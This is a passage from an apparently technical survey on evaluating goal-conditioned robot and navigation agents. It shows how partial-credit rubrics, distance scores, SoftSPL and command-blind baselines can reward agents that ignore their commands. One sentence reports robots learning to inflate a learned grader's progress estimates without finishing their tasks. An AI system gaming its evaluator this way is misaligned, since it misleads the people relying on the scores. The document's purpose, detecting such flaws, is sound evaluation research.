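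With a bad score, a faster statistical test can quickly favour the wrong policy, as the same example shows. For simplicity, assume that ξ is fixed at 0.5 and that each robot repeats its behaviour in every trial. With neutral stages, the apple-mover leads by 0.5 each time, so each pair of trials multiplies the evidence in its favour by 1.25. The evidence passes 20 after 14 pairs, and the evaluator declares the apple-mover the better policy. With binary success, the evidence always stays at 1. With goal-specific stages, the tomato-toucher leads by 0.25, so each pair multiplies the evidence in its favour by 1.125, and the evidence passes 20 after 26 pairs.

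So the neutral rubric gives the quickest decision, but it favours the robot that ignored the command. The result is statistically valid, because the test guarantees only that the winner has the higher average score, up to the chosen risk. It accepts any score between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures. Separating two policies sooner helps only if the score ranks them correctly. An evaluator who wants to detect drift is better off with a binary test that reaches no decision than with a rubric that confidently picks the wrong policy.

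Neutral stages can be reasonable if the aim is to measure motor skill. The apple-mover can grip, lift and carry, which the tomato-toucher hasn't shown it can do, so an engineer may well prefer to start from the apple-mover and fix its use of language. But the engineer should report the neutral score as a measure of motor skill, alongside a goal-specific score, because the neutral score can't support a claim of progress on the commanded task.

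### Naming the goal in every stage

Chen, Jain and colleagues name the target object at nearly every stage of their pick-and-place rubrics, and one of their tests suggests that this limits the credit given for picking up the wrong object. The robot had to take a slice of bread out of a box that also held corn, an orange and a lemon. A VLA called MolmoAct2 would pick up the wrong object and fail to go back for the bread. It succeeded in two of ten attempts and had a task progression of 0.32. Assuming the two successes earned full marks, the eight failures earned only 6 of the 40 available points. A rubric that accepted any object could have given each wrong pick most of the five points.

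A scoring program can be less strict than the rubric it applies. If a stage is called "grasp the tomato" but the program only checks whether the gripper has closed on something, the stage is neutral in practice and gives credit for grasping any object. The easiest way to check is to score an episode in which the robot moves the wrong object and see whether the program gives any points. A person can steer the robot by hand for this episode, so the evaluator doesn't need a trained policy.

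An agent can earn credit by accident even for a stage that requires the commanded object. In a further experiment, Chen, Jain and colleagues varied the wording of an instruction to put an apple in a pan. The VLA π0.5 succeeded when told "Put the red apple in the pan", but for several other wordings it had no successes and a task progression of 0.20. For one of these, "Put the apple away", they report that the arm moved at random without targeting the apple. The first of the five stages in their other pick-and-place rubrics is to have the gripper above the object, so the robot probably earned the 0.20 by passing over the apple, much as the corridor agent walks through B on its way to D. Requiring contact with the commanded object would make such accidents rarer, though a robot can also touch an object by chance.

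In some tasks, the early stages are the same for every command. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning robot actions from videos, used a staged progress score for a real robot that had to put a bottle in the correctly coloured bin. A robot that always chooses the same bin still has to grasp, lift and carry the bottle, and each of those steps is real progress whichever bin is correct. Naming the bottle in each stage makes no difference, since both goals involve the bottle. Only the stages from the choice of bin onwards can show whether the robot defaults to one bin. If there were four equally weighted stages and only the last depended on the bin, a robot that always used the wrong one would score 3/4 even with every stage correctly defined. An evaluator looking for drift should therefore report a separate score for the stages that depend on the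 command.

Scoring by stages can also give a successful attempt too little credit. A robot that completes the task should get full marks, so average progress should never be lower than the success rate. Yet on *RoboEval*'s pot-lifting task, π0.5 succeeded in 52% of trials with an average progress of 41%. In Chen, Jain and colleagues' cloth-folding task, a version of their system that took corrections from a vision-language model succeeded in 70% of attempts and scored 0.62 for progress. Unless the tables contain errors, some successful robots must have skipped stages, perhaps by taking a route that the rubric didn't cover. This penalises agents that reach the commanded goal in an unusual way. Evaluators can prevent this by giving a score of 1 whenever the final success condition holds, and using the stages only to grade failures.

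### Learned progress graders

Writing and checking stages for each task takes time, so researchers also train models to estimate progress from what the robot sees and does. *Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that use these estimates to monitor a robot and help it recover, provide training rewards, or decide when to replan. The paper's own system, ProWAM, estimates progress to adjust how much a robot policy relies on its predictions of future images. It learns to estimate progress from the content and time order of demonstrations, without human progress labels.

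Time order is a convenient source of training data, but a model trained on it may not learn to distinguish the commanded goal from other goals. In a typical set of demonstrations, each recording comes with the instruction that the demonstrator was following, and later frames are closer to completion. A model could fit such data well by detecting that the gripper is holding something and approaching a container, regardless of what it holds. It would then give the apple-mover a high score, as a rubric with neutral stages would. Taking the instruction as an input, as ProWAM's progress estimator does, makes it possible to avoid this error, but the network's scores may still not depend on the instruction, just as a policy's actions may not.

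An evaluator can expose the problem by pairing a video with the wrong instruction. More successful demonstrations wouldn't expose it, because they also come with the right instructions. For example, the model could grade a video of a robot putting an apple in a pan while a tomato lies on the table, once for "put the apple in the pan" and once for "put the tomato in the pan". The images are identical, so any difference in the grades must come from the instruction. The first grade should end near 1 and the second should stay near 0.

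The tomato needs to be visible in the video. Otherwise the model could reject the wrong instruction because the named object is missing, without tracking which object the robot moves. The test should also include failed attempts at the right object, since a model that grades every failure near 0 would pass the wrong-instruction test but be no more useful than binary success. For the tomato command, a good grader would score the robot that touched the tomato above the one that moved the apple. Robots have learned to raise GPT-5's progress estimates without finishing their tasks, which is a reason to run these checks before using a grader as a reward, and again on the trained policy's videos afterwards.

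## Distance reduction and agents that stop near familiar goals

Distance gives partial credit without a list of stages. The evaluator measures how far the agent was from the commanded goal at the start and at the end, and counts the difference as progress. This works even for single-stage tasks like the corridor. But an agent can also get closer by going to a different goal near the commanded one, and a distance score gives it credit for that.

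### Final distance, distance reduction and SoftSPL

Final distance is d(x_T, g), the distance from the agent's final position x_T to the commanded goal g. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting it alongside SPL, either in metres or divided by the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal. *OdorSpaces* (2026), in which agents search for the source of a smell, also reports it as a supplement to SPL.

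Distance reduction compares the final distance with the initial one:

R = 1 − d(x_T, g) / d(s₀, g),

where s₀ is the start. An agent that stops exactly at the goal scores 1, an agent that ends as far away as it began scores 0, and an agent that ends further away gets a negative score.

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, use the same name for the plain difference in metres, d(s₀, g) − d(x_T, g). They record it because it describes progress even when the agent never reaches a target. One agent they tested, a vision-language model that chose each action from its current camera image, reached none of its 200 targets and travelled 1.03 m on average. An agent can't get closer to its target by more than the distance it travels, so this agent's average reduction was at most 1.03 m, and its distance score would look nearly as bad as its success rate.

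SoftSPL multiplies distance reduction by the path-efficiency term from SPL:

SoftSPL = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

with ℓᵢ and pᵢ, the shortest and actual path lengths, as before. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, proposed it for agents that must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building. Their example is an agent that follows almost the shortest route but stops right at the edge of the 0.2 m success radius. Its success and SPL are both 0, the same as for an agent that never moved. The table shows some of their results in simulation, with no noise in the agents' movements.

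| Agent | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL | Mean final distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy, no position sensor | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.573 m |
| Classic mapping and route planning | 70.8% | 0.478 | 0.584 | 1.183 m |
| Learned policy, position estimated from depth images | 53.5% | 0.508 | 0.813 | 0.959 m |
| Learned policy, exact position given | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.388 m |

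The agent without a position sensor succeeded in a tenth of episodes, yet its SoftSPL was not far below that of the agent that always knew its exact position. Datta and colleagues conclude that it navigates reasonably well but misses the exact spot. The agent also scored higher on SoftSPL than the classic system, although the classic system succeeded seven times as often. The classic system sometimes takes a random action to get unstuck, which lengthens its routes. In the last row, SoftSPL is slightly lower than SPL because SPL gives full credit for reaching the goal, while SoftSPL takes off a little unless the agent stops exactly on it.

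Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021), in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, found a similar gap. Their baseline agent succeeded in 11.47% of episodes but had a SoftSPL of 0.683. They interpret SPL as a measure of how well an agent tracks its own position, and SoftSPL as a measure of how well it navigates, even in episodes that it fails.

That interpretation is reasonable for their experiments. The test buildings were new to the agents, so there was no familiar place nearby to go to instead, and an agent that ended close to the goal had probably been trying to reach it. The interpretation is much less safe when the agent knows the test environment and the held-out goals lie near training goals. SoftSPL is still used, for example in *SimWorld Studio* (2026), which describes it as rewarding partial progress toward the goal.

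### Straight lines, shortest paths and learned distances

All these scores depend on how the evaluator measures distance. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it can conceal drift. Suppose a wall separates D from A, and the only way to A is a 14 m side passage that begins at the start. An agent that stops at D is 2 m from A in a straight line, so its distance reduction is 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. To reach A, it would have to walk 10 m back to the start and then 14 m along the passage, a total of 24 m. By shortest path, its score is 1 − 24/14 = −0.71, which is correctly negative because the agent went the wrong way.

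Some papers use both kinds of distance. Campari, Lamanna and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning of Reusable Abstract Models for Object Goal Navigation*, calculate SoftSPL from shortest paths, but they also report the straight-line distance to the nearest goal point, minus the 1 m success radius. An agent that stops behind a wall from the goal could therefore score well on straight-line distance but poorly on SoftSPL.

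When the goal is an instruction or an image, the evaluator may have no goal coordinates and may need a learned progress estimate instead of a distance. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (2019) added one to an agent that follows written route instructions. The agent estimated how much of the instruction it had completed. This estimate rose as the agent approached the goal, and the agent used it to decide when to return to its previous viewpoint.

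That is a sensible use of a learned estimate, but using one to grade the agent on held-out goals is riskier, because the model may confuse a held-out goal with a nearby training goal. If the model estimated that A was only 0.5 m from D, the default-seeker's score under command A would rise from 0.83 to 0.96. Before using a learned distance, an evaluator should at least compare it with measured distances between held-out goals and their nearest training goals.

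Shortest-path distance is the best choice when a map is available, but it doesn't solve the problem. The original corridor has no walls, so the shortest path is a straight line.

### What an agent earns by always stopping at its default goal

Suppose an agent stops at its default goal g₀ whatever the command is. Then x_T = g₀, and its distance reduction is

R = 1 − d(g₀, g) / d(s₀, g).

An agent that stops at the default goal has a positive distance reduction whenever the commanded goal is nearer to the default goal than to the start. In an open room, this includes every goal on the default goal's side of the line midway between the start and the default goal. In the corridor, it includes every goal beyond +5 m.

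Once the default-seeker's default is fixed, both distances in the formula, and therefore its score, depend only on where the tester places the goals. It would average 0.78 with goals at +12, +13 and +8 m, but −0.87 with goals at −10, −12 and −13 m. The short-stopper would score 0.60 on both tests. A tester who chose the first set would conclude that the default-seeker generalizes better to new goals, even though it ignores them all.

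The next table gives the scores for the corridor's actual held-out goals.

| Agent | A (+12 m) | B (+6 m) | C (−10 m) | Mean | Mean with negatives cut to 0 | SoftSPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default-seeker | 0.83 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Nearest-familiar agent | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Short-stopper | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

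The nearest-familiar agent ranks first, although it stops only at its two training goals. It places ahead of the short-stopper, which always heads for the commanded goal. The order is the same by mean final distance, which is 2.7 m for the nearest-familiar agent, 3.7 m for the short-stopper and 8.7 m for the default-seeker.

SoftSPL narrows the gap without changing the order. It lowers the nearest-familiar agent's score only under B, where the agent walks 10 m for a goal 6 m away and its score falls from 0.33 to 0.33 × 6/10 = 0.20. Under A and C, the agent stops before it has walked the length of the shortest path, so the efficiency term stays at 1. SoftSPL penalizes stopping early only through the distance that remains. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark in which an instruction may name an object that isn't in the room, argues that metrics shouldn't reward agents for declaring themselves finished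 too soon. Its main score requires the agent to reach the right room, explore it sufficiently and decide correctly whether the object is there.

Some papers also report the shortest distance to the goal at any point on the path, as *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) does for agents that must find an object before answering a question about it. This measure has the same weakness as any-time success. Under B, the default-seeker and the nearest-familiar agent would both get a minimum distance of 0 m, while the short-stopper would get 2.4 m.

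### What happens to negative scores

Datta and colleagues note that progress can be negative, and their formula keeps negative values. The documentation for *SoftSPL*, the version built into the AI Habitat simulator, describes the progress term only as one minus a ratio of distances. Evaluators using ready-made software should check the code to see whether it sets negative values to 0, because this can change the result considerably.

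In the corridor, setting negative scores to 0 raises the default-seeker's mean from 0.06 to 0.39. Under command C, the default-seeker walks 10 m in the wrong direction but gets the same 0 as an agent that stayed at the start. Only command C distinguishes the default-seeker from the nearest-familiar agent, so this change removes part of the best evidence of a default goal.

There is a reasonable case for cutting off negative scores, because the formula divides by the initial distance and a goal close to the start can therefore produce a large negative score. If the tester commanded a goal at −2 m, the default-seeker would score 1 − 12/2 = −5, and this one episode would dominate its average. But the tester can prevent this by keeping goals away from the start. Garg and colleagues require a target to be at least 4.5 m from the start if it is in another room, and at least 2.25 m if it is in the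 same room.

Reporting the reduction in metres also helps. The start and D are 10 m apart, so by the triangle inequality the default-seeker can never end up more than 10 m further from a goal than it began. However, distant goals then count for more in the average. Reports using either version can usefully include the number of episodes in which the agent ended further from the commanded goal than it started.

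SoftSPL multiplies progress by path efficiency, so when progress is negative, a less efficient path gets a better score. If the default-seeker wandered for 40 m before stopping at D under command C, it would score −1 × 10/40 = −0.25, compared with −1 for walking straight there. Evaluators who keep negative values should therefore also report distance reduction by itself.

### Plotting the score against familiarity

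To show how much of a score comes from held-out goals that happen to lie near training goals, an evaluator can plot each episode's distance reduction against h, the distance from the commanded goal to the nearest training goal. For an agent that always stops at that training goal, the score is

R = 1 − h / L,

where L is the distance from the start to the commanded goal. Among goals at the same L, its score falls in a straight line as h increases. The short-stopper's score stays at 0.60 for all of them. The nearest-familiar agent therefore beats the short-stopper exactly when h is less than 0.4L. For goals 10 m from the start, this means any held-out goal within 4 m of a familiar one.

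In the corridor, A and C are each 2 m from a training goal and B is 4 m from one. The nearest-familiar agent scores 0.83 and 0.80 at 2 m and 0.33 at 4 m. Part of that drop occurs because B is closer to the start, so a real test should compare goals at similar distances from the start. The default-seeker doesn't follow this pattern. It scores 0.83 and −1 for two goals equally close to a training goal. Its scores make sense only when plotted against distance to D, the suspected default, again among goals at similar distances from the start.

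The line could also fall without drift, because goals far from the training goals may be harder to reach even for an agent that tries to reach them. But if the points lie close to the predicted 1 − h/L, the agent is probably stopping at familiar goals. Its end positions can confirm this.

Another precaution is to compare the agent with one that doesn't receive the command. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (2019), which measures progress toward the goal, includes agents with no language input for this purpose. In *Shifting the Baseline*, some agents that received only one type of input even ended 0.06 m closer to the target than the full model did.

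### Correct steps toward the wrong goal

Scoring each action instead of the end point might seem to avoid the problem. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measured per-action accuracy, which is the share of an agent's actions that are optimal for the commanded goal:

Acc = (number of actions on an optimal route to g) / (number of actions taken).

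An action counts as optimal if it is the best move from the agent's current position. Suppose each metre in the corridor is one action and the final stop is not counted. Under command A, the default-seeker walks 10 m toward D, and every metre also brings it closer to A, so its accuracy is 100%. Under B, the first 6 m are correct and the last 4 m are wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. Under C, its accuracy is 0%.

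The nearest-familiar agent scores 100% on A, 60% on B and 100% on C, while the short-stopper scores 100% on all three. Unlike distance reduction, per-action accuracy therefore ranks the short-stopper first, but only because the test includes B. With A and C alone, the two agents would tie at 100%. As with distance reduction, the score depends on whether the tester placed goals where going to the default requires a wrong step.

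Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in simple grid mazes. In one test, each maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its accuracy was 76.0% with the key and 74.3% in the same mazes without it, while its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, both differences could easily be due to chance. Accuracy can miss this kind of attraction because walking to a key on an optimal route does not lengthen the path.

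Another test had a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and had an accuracy of 97.2%, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal actions moved toward the key. The 75% is suggestive rather than conclusive, because random wrong moves would also bring the model closer to the key some of the time. Even so, the direction of the wrong moves is better evidence of a competing goal than the overall accuracy is. In the corridor, for example, all of the default-seeker's wrong steps lead toward D.

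Scores that compare the whole path with a reference path have the same weakness. *SimWorld Studio* uses one called normalized dynamic time warping, which aligns the agent's path with the shortest path to the goal and rewards a close match. If the reference path has a point at every metre, the default-seeker's path under command A matches the first 10 m exactly and misses only the last two points, by 1 m and 2 m.

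### The value of a near miss

A near miss can be very useful to the user. Someone waiting at A for a delivery would rather the robot stopped 2 m away than 4.8 m away, and wouldn't care whether it had been heading for D. For that person, the default-seeker is better than the short-stopper, and final distance correctly reflects this. Binary success would give both robots 0. Datta and colleagues proposed SoftSPL because they objected to this kind of scoring.

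But usefulness is separate from obedience to the command. The default-seeker is useful at A because of where A is, and the same robot stops 20 m from someone waiting at C. Its distance score predicts its future usefulness only if future commands are distributed like the test goals. An evaluator can reasonably report final distance as a measure of usefulness, as long as nobody cites it as evidence that the agent followed the command.

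Changing the commanded goal slightly while keeping the same start is a better test of whether an agent follows the command, and it would work even for an agent that never succeeds. If the tester moves the commanded goal from +12 to +13 m, the short-stopper's end point moves from +7.2 to +7.8 m, but the default-seeker still stops at +10 m. The nearest-familiar agent also still stops at +10 m, because its end point changes only when the commanded goal crosses +1 m, the midpoint between its two training goals.

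### When stopping short looks like drift

Even an exact end position can be ambiguous, because D lies on the way to A and E lies on the way to C. Suppose another short-stopper covers 80% of the distance to each goal. When sent to A, it stops at +9.6 m, within D's success radius, and when sent to C, it stops at −8 m, exactly at E. An evaluator who saw only these two end points could reasonably call it a nearest-familiar agent, although it was heading for the commanded goal both times.

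Goal B distinguishes the two agents. The 80% short-stopper stops at +4.8 m, short of B, while the nearest-familiar agent walks past B to D. A useful test therefore includes some held-out goals that lie between the start and a familiar goal, or off to one side, so that stopping short and going to the familiar goal lead to different places.

In real buildings, telling failures apart may require examining each episode. Campari and colleagues examined 200 randomly sampled failures of agents searching for a named type of object. They sorted the failures into going to a correct object but not getting close enough, approaching a wrong object, and failures of exploration and memory. Approaching a wrong object was the largest group, which they attribute mainly to recognition errors. Because a wrong object can be close to a correct one, a short final distance would not have shown which of these failures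 had occurred.

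## What an agent that ignores the command would score

A goal-conditioned agent's score is easier to interpret beside that of a command-blind agent, whose policy π(a | s) picks actions from the state alone. If the command-blind agent does nearly as well, the test gives little evidence that the goal-conditioned agent followed its commands.

In the corridor, the default-seeker can serve as the agent that ignores the command. It scores 0% on binary success at the stop, but 33% on any-time success and 53% on per-action accuracy.

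### Removing the command or training without it

An evaluator can build a command-blind agent by removing the command from the finished agent at test time, for example by giving a robot an empty instruction, or by training a second policy on the same data without the command. Removing the command requires no extra training, while training the second policy took Fang and colleagues about three hours on eight high-end GPUs for one simulated benchmark.

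Removing the command from a trained agent's input shows how much that agent depends on it. This can understate what a command-blind policy could score, because an agent that always had a command in training may behave erratically without one. Suppose the default-seeker goes to D under every command but stays at the start when it gets none. Its any-time success without a command would be 0, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that any agent ignoring the command would score 0 in the corridor. A policy trained without commands is less likely to have this problem, because it has learned to act on its observations alone.

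Fang and colleagues built command-blind policies in both ways for a method that strengthens a robot's response to instructions. The robot executes the action

a = a_blind + ω(a_full − a_blind),

where a_full is the policy's action with the instruction, a_blind is the action without it, and ω is a number such as 1.5 that exaggerates the difference. The method generally worked better when a_blind came from a separately trained policy, which they call a "cleaner" estimate of what the images alone suggest. They also tried training a single policy with some of its instructions missing, so that it could supply both actions. That policy became much worse at following instructions.

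### Robots without instructions on LIBERO

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks whose test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. Fang and colleagues removed the instructions at test time from three VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a fourth, Qwen3-VL-GR00T, with and without instructions. The table gives success rates in percent for LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

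| Policy | Instructions | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Yes | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Removed at test time | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
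| π0.5 | Removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | Yes | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T | Never in training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well on the Object tasks without instructions as with them, and π0.5 keeps more than half of its average success rate. Fang and colleagues describe all three of their policies as retaining high performance, but that description hardly fits π0's 18.5%. The policy trained without instructions averaged 71.4% on LIBERO, so π0's low score doesn't mean that an agent that ignores the command would do badly there. Because the models differ, we can't tell from these numbers how well π0 would have done if it had also been trained without instructions.

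On LIBERO-Goal, every command-blind policy succeeds in at most 11% of episodes. In the other three groups, each scene has only one task, so a policy can tell from the images what to do. LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten tasks, so a policy that always completed the same task, or completed one at random each time, would succeed in 10% of episodes. Three of the four command-blind results are within 0.25 percentage points of 10%.

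In general, if no behaviour can complete two tasks at once, the best possible success rate for a command-blind agent is

the average over scenes of max over g of p(g | scene),

where p(g | scene) is how often the tester commands goal g in that scene. This is 100% when every scene has one command and 10% when a scene has ten equally frequent ones.

Lian and colleagues give a related limit on how much an agent's actions can reveal about its instruction:

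I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the measure Zhou and colleagues used, applied here to the instruction ℓ and the action a, given the images v. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If the scene determines the instruction, both sides are 0, even for an agent that would obey any instruction perfectly. With ten equally likely instructions, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

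A high command-blind score therefore doesn't prove that the full agent ignores its instructions. With instructions, π0.5 succeeds on 98.0% of the Goal tasks, so it must be using them there. On the Spatial and Object tasks, we can't tell from the success rate whether it does. Even the large gap on the Goal tasks is limited evidence, because all ten are training tasks. An agent that could only choose the closest training task would get a perfect score, and the same policies often revert to training tasks when Fang and colleagues give them altered instructions.

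### A small average gap on RoboCasa

Lian and colleagues also compared policies on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, with 50 attempts per task. The policy with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of attempts and the one trained without them in 44.6%. They conclude that the training and test scenes are so similar that a robot can succeed without relying on its instructions.

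That seems right for the average, where a gap of three points could easily be chance. On individual tasks, the command-blind policy did better on ten of the 24 and equally well on one. But without the command, success fell from 60% to 26% at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, and from 56% to 20% at moving one from a cutting board to a tiered basket. Those drops are too large to be chance with 50 attempts, so instructions probably matter for some of the tasks.

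Both policies also fail more than half the time, which makes the gap hard to interpret. If the robot often drops objects, choosing the right one won't raise its success rate much.

Training a policy without commands can also understate the baseline. In another experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on real-robot recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. The command-blind policy imitated the recordings almost as closely as the full policy, with an error of 0.13 against 0.08, but it succeeded in close to 0% of the simulated attempts, compared with 55.2% for the corresponding policy with instructions.

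Lian and colleagues treat this as the key evidence that policies learn shortcuts from images. However, *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which robots often completed the standard SimplerEnv tasks without instructions, so a command-blind agent could probably score above 0% there. If there are several command-blind agents, the evaluator should use the one with the highest score.

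### Commands that ask for what the agent would do anyway

Even an agent with no default goal can sometimes succeed without following commands, through general competence alone. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) tested wheeled robots on 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park. The standard VLA largely ignored the language but could still carry out commands such as "move between the rows of chairs", because a robot that avoids collisions tends to stay between the rows anyway. It struggled to get within 0.5 m of a particular object, since avoiding obstacles can steer a robot away from its target.

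Glossop and colleagues didn't test an agent that ignores the command, so they can't say how many successes came from collision avoidance alone. Running a simple obstacle-avoiding program with no language input would give an estimate. If that program reliably succeeded on an instruction, another agent's success on the same instruction would be poor evidence of instruction following.

A similar effect appeared with a robot arm. An improved system, trained on several alternative instructions for the same scene, performed about as well as the standard VLA when the table held no distracting objects, but succeeded twice as often when it did. The standard VLA often wavered between plausible actions, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth. An agent that makes little use of its command can therefore fail without reaching any goal, and an evaluator who looked only for a default goal would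 miss this kind of failure.

The time limit also matters. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They first trained an agent, C-VPT, to imitate expert play without instructions, then fine-tuned it to follow instructions by adapting the method behind the Minecraft agent STEVE-1. They called the result C-Steve-1.

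Over full games, C-VPT scored 97.7% on a measure that combines its success rates for all 22 of Crafter's achievements. These include placing a table and making a stone sword, so if an evaluator commanded either task and waited long enough, the agent would appear to obey almost every time. To prevent this, the *CrafterDojo* test allows only ten steps and supplies the necessary materials at the start. Under these conditions, C-Steve-1 succeeded nearly every time in 100 attempts at each of six short tasks, while C-VPT did poorly. The gap was widest for placing a furnace and making stone tools, which C-VPT rarely did by chance within ten steps.

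The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction, because C-Steve-1 also had extra training. Running C-Steve-1 with the wrong instruction would separate the two effects. If it still made the stone sword when told to place a furnace, the extra training would explain its success.

### Responding to a command without succeeding more often

An agent can also respond to commands without scoring above a command-blind baseline. Park and colleagues studied instructions about how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end", as opposed to instructions about which task to do. They collected failed attempts by five VLAs in SimplerEnv, and a vision-language model wrote a correction for each failure. The robot then tried again from the same start under three conditions:

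- with the original instruction and a new random seed, which gives it another chance but no new information
- with the correction added to the instruction
- with an inverted correction, which has the same form but gives the opposite advice, such as left instead of right

The command-blind baseline is a plain retry with a new seed. With the three general-purpose VLAs, the robot recovered from 28.2% of its failures on a plain retry, 12.8% when given the correction and 11.8% when given the inverted correction. Without the baseline, an evaluator might have credited the corrections with the 12.8% recovery rate.

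The plain retry had an advantage because it used a new seed, while the corrected attempts kept the seed that had already failed. Comparing a correction with its opposite is fairer, and the difference wasn't large enough to rule out chance for any of the five VLAs. Bad advice doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked by hand matched the actual failure.

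Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one instruction covers a whole episode. They wrote new instructions describing the robot's movement in each part of an episode and trained the five VLAs on them. They trained control versions for the same amount on the original instructions. To measure the response to corrections directly, they compared each robot's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. They counted the robot as responding if its path under the correction lay further in the specified direction. An agent that ignored corrections would pass this test half the time.

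| Training | Recovered on plain retry | Recovered with correction | Recovered with opposite correction | Moved in the specified direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | About 53% |
| Detailed instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | About 84% |

The detailed training greatly changed how the robots moved, but corrections still turned slightly fewer failures into successes than plain retries. Corrections beat retries for only one of the five VLAs, by 21.0% to 16.5%, which could easily be chance. A success rate near the command-blind baseline is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores its commands. The short-stopper is an extreme case, since it always responds to the command but never succeeds.

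Park and colleagues also designed tests whose baseline is known without building a command-blind agent. In one, the instruction tells the robot which end of a carrot to grasp, naming each end in half the episodes. A robot that ignores the instruction will match it in 50% of its successful grasps. The robots with detailed training matched it in 18 of 51 successful grasps, or 35%. In a similar test of where to place a spoon, they matched it in 20 of 45. These robots responded to corrections about direction, but not to these less familiar instructions.

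### Subtracting the baseline in the corridor

Once an evaluator knows what a command-blind agent earns, it is tempting to subtract it from every score. For distance reduction in the corridor, the adjusted score is R − b, where b is the default-seeker's score. Some goals leave more room for improvement than others, so the evaluator might also divide each difference by the room left above the baseline:

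R′ = (R − b) / (1 − b).

A score of 0 then means the agent does no better than one that ignores the command, and a score of 1 means it reaches the goal exactly. The table shows averages over the three held-out goals.

| Agent | Distance reduction | After subtraction | After subtraction and division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default-seeker | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest-familiar agent | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
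| Short-stopper | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

Subtracting the baseline correctly brings the default-seeker to 0. But subtracting any baseline lowers every agent's average by the same amount, so the nearest-familiar agent stays ahead of the short-stopper. For example, an agent that always stopped at +6 m would average 0.30, well above the default-seeker, because it would stop exactly at B and halfway to A. Using 0.30 as the baseline leaves the nearest-familiar agent with 0.36 and the short-stopper with 0.30.

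Dividing by the remaining room widens the gap. The formula simplifies to

R′ = 1 − d(x_T, g) / d(g₀, g),

where g₀ is the default goal, so it compares the agent's final distance with the distance from the default goal to the commanded one. D is only 2 m from A. The short-stopper stops 4.8 m from A and scores 1 − 4.8/2 = −1.40 there, which outweighs its 0.40 on B and 0.80 on C. Held-out goals near the default count most under this formula, and those are the goals for which stopping at a familiar place looks best.

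A tester can avoid subtraction by choosing goals in pairs on opposite sides of the start, at equal distances. The distances from any stopping point to the two goals add up to at least the distance between them (the triangle inequality), so an agent that stops in the same place under both commands can't average more than 0. With goals at +12 m and −12 m, the default-seeker scores 0.83 and −0.83, which average 0.

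This removes the reward for ignoring the command. But the nearest-familiar agent still averages 0.75 on that pair, higher than the short-stopper's 0.60, because it uses the command to choose between D and E.

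## Rates of reaching the commanded goal and the default goal

Binary success, partial credit and distance measure performance only on the commanded goal, so they don't show whether the agent reached a different goal. To count those cases, an evaluator can check every goal's condition at the end of each episode.

Evaluators summarise these counts with two rates. The biased rate is the share of episodes in which the agent carries out the scene's training task instead of the commanded one. In the corridor, with D as the training task, it is 100% for the default-seeker, 67% for the nearest-familiar agent and 0% for the short-stopper. The language following rate is the number of times the agent completes the commanded task divided by the number of times it completes any feasible task. It is 0% for the default-seeker and the nearest-familiar agent, which stop only at training goals. It is undefined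 (0/0) for the short-stopper, which reaches no goal.

### Altered instructions on LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to measure how often robots fall back on a scene's training task. It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives instructions for other tasks that are possible there. The policies saw few or no demonstrations of these tasks in fine-tuning. The benchmark has four suites:

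- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
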